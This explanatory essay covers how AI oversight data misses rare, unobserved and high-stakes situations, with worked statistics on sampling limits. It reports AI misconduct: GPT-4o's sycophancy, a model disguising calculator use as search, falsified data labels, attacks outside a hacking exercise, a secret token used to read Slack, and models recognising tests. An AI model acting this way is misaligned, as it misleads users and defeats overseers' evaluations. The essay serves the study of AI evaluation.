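# Oversight data gathered in calm conditions, and what it misses

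## Oversight data and what is meant by calm conditions

Oversight data consists of the records people use to judge or correct an AI system. It includes people's ratings of the system's answers, the results of deliberate attempts to make it fail, its test scores, and those logs of real use that somebody has read. Developers rely on these records when they train a model, decide whether to release it, and look for faults afterwards. Much of the data comes from situations that are easy to observe, but the system later works in many that are not.

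At midday, a tester might send a chatbot a sentence about wanting to die. The chatbot answers with sympathy and a crisis line number, and the tester marks the reply as safe after just these two messages. Some weeks later, the same model receives the same sentence at 3 a.m., two hundred messages into a conversation with a person who has not slept. The tester's mark covers only the midday reply, and the model may not respond as safely at 3 a.m. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT may point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

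### Four streams of records

Human feedback is people's judgements of a model's answers. Developers use it to choose which behaviour training will strengthen. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements. They can also come more directly from users, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. Developers also pay people to judge answers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate and criticise the replies.

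In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards the system needs before release.

Evaluations are sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and they inform the decision whether to launch a model. Some carry more weight in that decision than others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety evaluations able to block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, while tests for deception and invented facts were used more to track progress.

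Reviewed logs are records of real use that a person or a program has examined. Developers use them to decide what to repair in a released model and how to deal with particular users. OpenAI, for instance, sends the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to a small team, which can ban accounts. Logs can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search past conversations for users whose mood got worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

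The streams of oversight data overlap, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it seems. In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to its model GPT-4o, which flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Before the release, evaluations had generally looked good and a small group of users had liked the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, then began to withdraw it three days later. The update's training had included a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI also counts such clicks when it tries a model on a small group of users. Users' taste for flattery could therefore raise both a reply's score in training and the model's score in the trial.

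### Six dimensions of calm

Calm conditions are situations in which observing is easy and little is at stake. Six features of a situation matter, and each can be calm or uncalm.

| Dimension | Calm value | Uncalm value |
|---|---|---|
| The user's state | Composed, rested, clear about the request | Suicidal, manic, panicking or without sleep |
| What is at stake | Nothing follows from a wrong answer | A life, a drug dose, data that nobody can restore |
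| Effort of any attacker | No attacker, or one who gives up after a few tries | An attacker with weeks to spend and software to automate the attempts |
| Length of the interaction | One question and one answer | Hundreds of messages, perhaps over several days |
| Tools and surroundings | Searches return current results, files are in place | Outages, stale sources, events that are still unfolding |
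| The overseer | A rested reviewer with time for each case | A tired reviewer with a long queue who approves by habit |

The table leaves out the time of day because other rows cover its effects. At 3 a.m., both the user and the overseer are likely to be tired, and there may be no overseer awake.

A test can be harsh in one respect and calm in the others. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the industry's pre-release evaluations as including many prompts chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. It would be wrong to call such data calm without saying in which respect. Experts wrote the simulated tasks in *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models support people in crisis, and the user's side of its longer conversations follows a script. The simulated user sounds desperate, but nobody's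 life depends on the reply, and a bad answer does not make the simulated user any worse.

Tools and surroundings matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs, searching the web or editing files. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that a single agent's run can depend on hundreds of such steps and on temporary network failures. Surroundings matter in ordinary chat too. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and confidently described a weaker earthquake somewhere else. When the user objected, it replied that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. A test question about an earthquake from the previous year would have been easier, because the sources would have been updated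 by then.

The last row concerns people and would belong in the table even if the AI system behaved identically everywhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for the user's permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says this suggests that review can become habitual, but grants that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The 97% alone is not enough to tell whether users are careless or are carefully approving harmless requests. That would require the approval rate among requests that should have been refused. High volume also strains professional reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A reviewer's "no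 problem found" is recorded the same way whether the review took ten minutes or two seconds.

"Calm" describes the conditions in which people gathered the data. It gives no information about the failure rate in other conditions. The failure rate is the share of cases, in a stated condition, in which the system does what it should not. Oceanographers have a similar problem with wave heights. Many records are visual estimates by ships' crews, and captains steer around storms when they can. In *Assessment of the reliability of wave observations from voluntary observing ships*, Gulev, Grigorieva and colleagues (2003) compared these reports with satellite measurements and found that the reports understate high waves even in well-sampled regions. They called this a "fair weather bias". The bias is a property of the record and is not evidence that ships break up in high seas. Detecting it took an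 independent instrument.

An AI system may likewise do well in conditions that its oversight data barely covers, or it may have improved since the last complaint. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that an update had raised the rate of safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had created those conversations to imitate high-risk situations, so the result is encouraging but doesn't measure how the model responds in real ones.

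### Deployment distribution, distribution shift and coverage gap

A condition here is a describable kind of situation in which people use the system, such as a long conversation with a person in crisis or a programming task during a network outage. The deployment distribution is the mix of all conditions that occur in real use, weighted by their share of traffic. No developer has a complete list of these conditions, and their shares keep changing.

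Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the data and those in which the system is later used. It can arise simply as time passes. OpenAI lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasons among the causes. After the sycophancy episode, for example, the company wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier. Other shifts are deliberate, as when testers fill an evaluation with attacks that are rare in real traffic. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for the finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world.

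A coverage gap is narrower than a shift. It is a condition that occurs in real use but is missing from the oversight data, or too rare there to support a conclusion. If the share of medical questions doubles, that is a shift, but it is not a gap if the data includes enough medical questions of the relevant kinds.

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in six public benchmarks of health questions by sorting their contents. They had a language model label 18,707 consumer queries, and two physicians who checked a sample of 80 found the labels reasonable in 97% of cases. Single questions with no surrounding conversation made up 91.9% of the queries. Only 73 queries mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those were posts from an internet forum. The newest group of benchmarks, which includes the simulated conversations between users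 and chatbots, contained nine such queries. Nine correct responses would be little evidence of reliability, because a model that mishandled one such query in ten would still have an almost 40% chance of getting all nine right.

Rajkomar and colleagues argue only that the benchmarks can't be used to find out whether models perform worse on the missing queries. Their count also covers only public benchmarks. Developers have private tests, and OpenAI, for example, has tested its models' answers to questions about suicide, so some developers may have data that the public benchmarks lack.

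### Rare conditions, unobserved conditions and rare outputs

People often describe failures as "too rare to catch", a phrase that covers three different problems. A remedy for one may not help with another.

Sometimes the condition itself is rare. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put that at the equivalent of 560,000 people, and the mental health professionals they interviewed thought that the company might be understating the risk. At that rate, a developer would have to sample about 1.4 million users at random to find a thousand such cases. Seeking out such cases, or writing tests that imitate them, takes far less work, but the developer then has to allow for their true share when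 estimating an overall rate.

Some common conditions of use never appear in oversight data. For their main experiments, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. This very large sample left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic that reaches the models through other companies' software, chats that users had set as temporary, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. Attaching a file, for example, is ordinary use. Anthropic's human review is similarly limited to users who opt in, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Collecting ten times as many conversations from the same sources would reveal nothing new about the excluded traffic. Studying that traffic requires access to the missing records, with the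 users' consent, or a substitute such as conversations shared by volunteers.

A condition can be both rare and unobserved. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators in early 2025 searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Until they did, the company could not have known whether distress was rare. One of the first warnings came instead from puzzling emails that users sent to the company's leaders.

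The remaining case is a rare output in an ordinary condition. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce many good replies and an occasional bad one. OpenAI found that some of its models would use a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a small deception that the company named "calculator hacking". In GPT-5.4 it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 turns. These users were not in crisis, and no attacker was involved. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen turns has about a 70% chance of seeing no examples, and a red team looking for dangerous requests has little reason to examine ordinary ones. Seeking out unusual users does not help either. It helps to collect a very large number of replies to ordinary requests and check each one with a reliable automatic method. Even OpenAI's large-scale method, which has an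 unreleased model rewrite replies in past conversations, cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

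## How feedback, red-teaming and evaluations are collected, and which situations drop out

Difficult situations drop out of oversight data a few at a time, rather than in one deliberate step, as people write prompts, decide whether to take part, work to deadlines and choose what to count. Many of these losses have good reasons, such as privacy or the protection of research participants, so a developer can't simply reverse them.

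### From a prompt to a score

Collecting human feedback begins with a prompt that somebody supplies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes one such collection. About 40 contractors wrote some of the prompts, and customers had typed the others into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The model then produced several answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differed, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. Each pair in a ranking counted as one comparison, so ranking four answers gave six comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

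Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model reads a prompt with an answer and produces a number, r. Fitting adjusts these numbers until they agree with the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

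Suppose a user writes late at night that her manager has ignored an email, and asks whether she should resign at once. Answer A suggests waiting until morning, and answer B praises her courage. A half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1, is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. The rater picks B. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here that is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. If the rater had picked A, the penalty would have been about 0.31. To reduce the 1.31 penalty, the software raises B's score and lowers A's.

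The scores then train the language model through reinforcement learning, and no person reads most of the answers it writes during training. OpenAI combines several reward signals at this stage, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to both scores in the example leaves the prediction at 73%. A comparison between two dangerous answers therefore teaches the reward model which one is less dangerous, but not that both are unacceptable. If the language model never produced a good answer for the rater to see, the data won't contain one, however careful the rater is.

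The score r also depends only on the text, so a tester at noon and a user who has not slept for two days get the same r for the same words. The score may be badly wrong for text unlike anything the raters compared.

### Situations that raters do not see

The rater who picked answer B doesn't risk his own job. He can judge whether an answer is polite, accurate and clear, but he never learns whether the user resigned or how she felt about it a week later. Clicks from real users have a milder form of the same weakness, because the user lives with the outcome but usually clicks before it happens.

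Some prompts never reach a rater. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal information out of their training prompts, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes filtering training data to reduce personal information. This filtering protects people, but a message that names a hospital, a drug and a former husband is harder to clean than a request for a poem, so a developer who discards whatever is hard to clean will lose more messages like the first. Blanking out the names and keeping the rest of the message loses much less.

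Unclear cases are dropped next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports training on comparisons in which the rater found one answer clearly better, and discarding pairs of similar quality. This makes sense statistically because near-ties are mostly noise, but some are close because the case is hard to judge. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier research in which a message to GPT-4o mentioned a lost job and then asked which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. GPT-4o listed nearby bridges. A hurried rater might find two such lists equally good, and the pair would be discarded. If the rater preferred the longer list, the effect would be worse, because the reward model would learn to favour it.

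Users' own ratings probably don't fill this gap. People in crisis do use ChatGPT, but rating a reply means stepping back from the conversation to judge a product, and someone who is panicking has little reason to do that. This is a plausible guess more than a measured fact. A developer could check it by comparing how often people rate replies in conversations that its software flags for distress and in other conversations. Even if people in distress rated replies often, their ratings could mislead, because a person in a manic state may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that feeds the mania.

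Research ethics rightly keeps real crises out of studies. Ajmani and colleagues studied how people experience chatbots during a mental health crisis, and worked with clinicians to design the study to avoid harm. They asked 53 adults in the United States to write afterwards about the one occasion they remembered best. They used a written survey because earlier research had suggested that writing carries less risk of reliving a trauma than speaking does, and because respondents can leave a survey more easily than an interview. They interviewed 16 mental health experts instead of the respondents. Nobody under 18 took part, so organisers of youth charities described what teenagers go through.

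Recording chatbots as they fail suicidal people, without stepping in, would be indefensible. But the study's careful design limits how its accounts can be used, because they come from people who survived, recovered enough to spend about 45 minutes on a survey, and followed the website or newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, where the team recruited. Researchers can learn from these accounts why people turn to a chatbot in a crisis, but not how often the chatbot fails them.

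### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o went through nearly every stage of this process, and OpenAI published a detailed account of what happened at each one. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together the changes, including the new signal from users' clicks, weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

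For example, using invented numbers, suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 3 points and a flattering reply 2, while the click signal gives the frank reply 1 point and the flattering reply 3. If clicks have a quarter of the primary signal's weight, the frank reply wins by 3.25 to 2.75. If they have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 5 to 4. Increasing the weight on clicks therefore makes training favor the flattering reply, even though no rater has changed their mind and neither signal is broken.

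The good results before launch came from evaluations on fixed sets of prompts and from an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their clicks, their choices between pairs of replies and their patterns of use. The testers who had doubts were staff who specialise in model behaviour, and they were mainly worried about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but had not instructed these testers to look for it.

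None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model and the model's mirroring of users, but had not yet built that work into the tests. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

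The A/B test ran on ordinary traffic, so it presumably reached some users who were lonely, angry or unwell. If so, their situations dropped out only when OpenAI added up the clicks, because a thumbs-up for a reply that endorses a harmful impulse counts the same as one for a good recipe. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and took too little account of how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

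This account comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. OpenAI said that each change may have contributed, but gave no figure for the effect of the clicks alone. It promised afterwards to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to add sycophancy tests. It also planned to let interested users try some models early and comment on them. Those volunteers could well notice flattery before an A/B test revealed it, but few people in a crisis are likely to sign up.

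### How red-teaming is organised

Red-teaming looks for failures that ordinary ratings miss, and it too depends on who takes part and for how long. Early exercises used many people for a short time each. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowd workers attack Anthropic's models in short conversations. The workers chose their own topics and were encouraged to stay within what they could tolerate. Most earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. They made 38,961 attacks in total, about 80% of which came from roughly 50 people.

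Paying workers per conversation rewards speed. A worker who spends an hour winning a model's trust earns less than one who tries five crude insults in that time. Workers also give less attention to topics that upset them than someone who means harm would. Volunteers have limited time too. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 visitors attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions. They held about 17,000 conversations, an average of between seven and eight each, which leaves about six or seven minutes per conversation.

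By 2026 developers were giving much of this work to specialist organisations, which receive a brief and access to the model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one such assessment, which tested whether the model could help somebody misuse biology. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI sent updated versions that were candidates for launch. SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, and the model came out on 17 November.

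In a short testing period, SecureBio tried several variants of the model, including one without the separate software that screens for dangerous biology. An early variant without that software rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have encountered the weakness only if another layer of safeguards had failed. Because the fix came late, outsiders had only a week with the configurations closest to release.

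Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days. For two of those days, it could run the model many times and read its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Few exercises with human testers could have found such a rare failure.

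Apollo used six simulated environments. Automation made tests easy to repeat, but somebody still had to think of each situation, and running one task ten thousand times gives no information about an environment that wasn't tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because the testing period was short.

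Red-teamers' instructions further narrow the situations they test. A specialist in biological misuse has no reason to pose as a sleepless student who wants reassurance. OpenAI also automates attacks with other AI models, which can run without breaks and adjust their approach after each answer, but instructions limit them too. For the fixed set of attacks on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told these models to get past earlier GPT models in biology, violence and cybersecurity.

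A paid tester usually stops earlier than a determined attacker would, because the contract ends or the release date arrives. The tester's job is also done once he can show that a safeguard fails, while a criminal who wants to use the answer has to keep going until he has everything he needs. Most testers also won't carry out the crime to find out whether the model's advice works. After the release, an attacker can work for as long as the model stays available and use tricks that other people have posted online. Attackers who adapt over many attempts succeed more often than a single try would suggest.

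Testers have advantages that attackers lack, however. They may test a model without its outer safeguards or read its chain of thought, and the developer does not ban their accounts. Three days of testing under these conditions can reveal as much as many weeks of guessing from outside. Hours alone are therefore a poor measure of whether a red team tried harder than later attackers.

### How developers build and run an evaluation

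An evaluation starts with a harm that somebody has already identified. OpenAI lists this as a weakness of traditional evaluations, because a new kind of misbehaviour needs a new evaluation and staff must first know what to measure. The prompts are then written by people, generated by a model, or taken from real traffic.

To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used real conversations chosen around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well. This is a sensible way to check whether known faults remain, but it is poorly suited to finding faults that only the new model has. It can also bias comparisons between the new model and the existing ones.

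If two equally safe models each fail on a different 1% of prompts, a test built from the older model's failures will make the newer one look a hundred times safer. The older model will fail almost every time, and the newer one about once in a hundred. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less often than GPT-6 Astra because the attacks had been aimed at earlier models. Some of the improvement may still be real. On ordinary coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, which nobody had picked for their difficulty, GPT-6 Astra had about half as many serious problems as GPT-5.6 Sol.

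A test's form matters as much as its subject. Many benchmarks consist of single questions, like most of the health queries that Rajkomar and colleagues sorted. When a test includes a conversation, OpenAI's standard method grades only the model's final reply, so a dangerous reply halfway through would go unnoticed if the final one was safe.

Some newer tests do better. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI now has a simulated user respond to whatever the model writes, and grades each of the model's replies. The published score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, which can obscure rare but serious failures. A conversation with 39 safe replies and one that tells a suicidal person how to end their life would score 97.5%, though that one reply could matter more to the person than all the others. Also reporting the share of conversations with at least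 one violation would make such cases visible.

Test environments tend to have working tools and no memory of the user. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, and a test that begins with an empty memory can't detect that. Developers have begun to test models with deliberately broken tools. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the test records whether the model admits this. Real outages are often less obvious, because a search may return half its results, or last week's, without an error message.

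Testers also often reach a model through its API, while most people use an app. The app adds standing instructions, memory and further safeguards, and answers can differ between the two. OpenAI tested for deception without the standard instructions that all its own products include to prevent it.

Small differences in wording can also have large effects. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Some of these attacks were attempts to tamper with software that other people build on. When the instructions left unclear whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500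 (0.4%). A company that tested only the explicit wording would have judged the model much more favourably than one that tested only the vague wording, and real users write both kinds of instructions.

### When a model recognises the test

Every difference described so far would exist even if the model never recognized a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, adds another difference because it may change how the model behaves. The clues can be simple, such as invented names, a suspiciously convenient password or an unusually tidy dilemma.

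Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported an early public example of a model recognising tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so, and at one point told the safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The researchers wanted to know what the model does when it believes a situation is real, and they could not learn that from this run.

Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails in 2% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 1%, but in real use, if the model believes the situation is real, it fails twice as often. A tester can search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested and set those runs aside. GPT-6 Astra made such remarks in about half of Apollo's runs at the highest reasoning setting. But the search will miss any runs in which a model recognises the test without writing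 that down.

A model may also be more careless in a test than it would be with real data, because it believes its surroundings are simulated. GPT-6 Astra often considered in its chain of thought that AISI's network might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it had correctly judged to be fake, the attacks would be weaker evidence of danger. AISI did not know how far this explained the results and was running further experiments. There is still reason to take the results seriously, because in earlier incidents models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then taken unauthorised actions in the real world.

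OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the 17th of that month. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the card's main findings that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model stays honest and within its instructions. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and challenges to become harder over time, so he takes an unchanged score to mean that developers are falling behind. He also thinks it safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested.

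His first point is a fair warning about comparing scores across models. His second claims more than the evidence supports, since signs of awareness could increase because a model notices more tests or because it more often mentions the ones it notices. Either way, testers have fewer and fewer runs in which they can be confident that the model took the situation to be real, as it almost always does in actual use.

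### Tests that are harsher than use

Tests do not always make a model look safer than it is, because developers deliberately make many of them harsher than ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its difficult safety tests do not represent average traffic, as it had for the results of GPT-5.2. It also runs many of these tests without the outer safeguards that a user would meet. AISI likewise switched off the software that would normally block GPT-6 Astra's attacks, to see what the model would attempt without it. In ordinary use, such safeguards might stop a failure before it reached a user.

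In tests reported in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI placed several models in simulated offices with email, sales and project software, and gave them ambiguous instructions that invited mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. The rate fell to 8.0% when OpenAI added the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to ask for approval. For GPT-6 Astra, the same change lowered the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The effect of leaving out those instructions depends on the model, so no single fixed adjustment can correct for a test's harshness.

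Harsh tests can cover situations so rare that a sample of real conversations might not contain any. They can also be a fair way to compare two models, as long as the test cases weren't chosen because one of the models had failed on them before.

The reply is weaker as an argument that a model which passes hard tests will surely manage easy ones. GPT-6 Astra's results are a good counterexample. In one hard test, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned hacking task, and the model never attacked it. In another, a safety check had just refused an action, and the model never tried to get round it. Yet when OpenAI replayed 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, its monitoring software flagged 34 cases of behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one of them, the user had only asked the model to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. The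 model took a secret access token from a running service's settings and used it, without asking, to read messages on the company's Slack.

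## Why good average scores say little about conditions that were hardly sampled

In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, the software flagged GPT-6 Astra about 6 times in every 10,000. That figure is an average over every kind of task in the set, so it doesn't show how the model behaves during a network outage. If the set contained only a handful of outages, the individual results won't help much either.

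### The overall rate as a weighted sum

The overall failure rate is a sum with one term for each condition:

overall failure rate = sum over conditions of (share of traffic × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose an invented chatbot has only two kinds of conversation. Ordinary ones make up 99.8% of its traffic, and it fails in 1 of 10,000. Conversations with people in crisis make up 0.2%, and it fails in 1 of 20. The sum is then

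0.998 × 0.0001 + 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0000998 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0002

The overall failure rate is about 2 in 10,000, and half of the failures come from the 0.2% of traffic that involves people in crisis. The failure rate for that group is 5%, which is 250 times the average.

The average can improve while the chatbot becomes more dangerous for people in crisis. Suppose an update cuts failures in ordinary conversations to 1 in 50,000 but raises the crisis failure rate from 5% to 7%. The overall rate falls from 2.0 to 1.6 in 10,000, so the update looks like a success. The average can also get worse without any change to the model. If the share of conversations involving a crisis doubles to 0.4%, perhaps after a natural disaster, the overall rate rises to 3 in 10,000.

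An overall failure rate can limit how high the rate in a single condition could be. No condition can contribute a negative amount to the overall rate, so none can contribute more than the total. Dividing the overall rate by a condition's share of the traffic therefore gives an upper limit on the failure rate there. For the crisis conversations, that is 0.0002 ÷ 0.002, or 10%. For a condition with 0.01% of the traffic, the same division gives 200%, so the chatbot could fail every time in that condition and still have the same average. Even the 10% limit assumes that the developer knows the overall rate exactly, but she has to estimate it from a sample.

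### What a clean sample can rule out

A random sample of 10,000 of the chatbot's conversations contains about 20 crisis conversations. Each has a 95% chance of going well, so there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that all 20 go well and the developer sees no crisis failure.

To find out what she may conclude from a clean result, let p be the true failure rate in a condition and n the number of conversations from it. If they are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline value solves

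(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, true failure rates up to about 3/n remain possible at 95% confidence.

With 20 conversations, the shortcut gives 15% and the exact equation gives 14%. Twenty crisis conversations without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and the chatbot's real rate of 5% is well below that. The 95% means that a chatbot with a failure rate above 14% would get through 20 conversations without a failure less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 14%.

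| Clean crisis conversations | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence | Random conversations needed to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Above 14% | 10,000 |
| 60 | Above 5% | 30,000 |
| 300 | Above 1% | 150,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 1.5 million |

These limits are too low if the conversations resemble one another. Twenty conversations with the same three people, or twenty test prompts written from one template, provide less information than twenty unrelated ones. The limits are also too low if the reviewer misses failures. If she misses half of them, twenty apparently clean conversations rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

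### How many miles would show that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. It calculates how far they would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles recorded for American drivers in 2013. The formula is C = 1 − R^n, where C is the confidence, R the chance of completing one mile without a fatality, and n the number of miles. This is the earlier equation with R in place of 1 − p.

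The answer is 275 million miles, the same as 3 divided by the human fatality rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That calculation assumes a perfect record. If there were some deaths and the developer wanted to estimate the rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until 96 deaths had occurred. At the human death rate, this would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need longer because they would cause fewer deaths. Test-driving is more useful for common outcomes. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car does no worse than they do.

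Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles are a total across all roads and all weather. Suppose 0.2% of them, or 550,000 miles, were driven through roadworks. Having no deaths in those miles would rule out only fatality rates above about 545 per 100 million miles, which is 500 times the average for human drivers.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock reason as if nobody knew anything about a car except its mileage. Engineers already have some confidence in a self-driving car, because nobody would develop one without many precautions. The writer and colleagues calculated how much safe driving adds to that confidence. The correction is fair, and it applies to chatbots too. A developer whose model has done well in thousands of simulated crisis conversations has more evidence than 20 real ones alone would provide.

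But according to the message, strong claims are also still hard to prove, and how confident people are after safe operation depends heavily on how confident they were before it. If a developer's confidence rests on simulations, 20 real conversations without a problem are too few to show whether the simulations were realistic.

### When the outcome affects what gets recorded

In the calculations so far, crisis conversations were rare in the sample, but each was as likely to be sampled as any other conversation, so a larger sample helps. Much oversight data isn't randomly sampled, and for that data a larger sample may not help at all.

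In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the reasons why some data is missing. If a server loses one log in ten by pure chance, the only problem is a smaller sample. The analyst can also handle gaps that depend only on something she can see. For example, users might rate long conversations less often than short ones. If the system logs the length of every conversation, and users rate good and bad conversations of the same length equally often, she can estimate the failure rate at each length and combine the results. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", which is confusing because the gaps are not random overall.

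Estimates can be biased when the chance of recording an outcome depends on the outcome itself. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 crisis conversations, of which 9,500 go well and 500 fail. One in ten users rates a conversation that went well. After a failure, most people close the app, and only one in a hundred leaves a rating. The developer receives 950 ratings of good conversations and 5 of bad ones, and calculates a failure rate of about 0.5% when the true rate is 5%.

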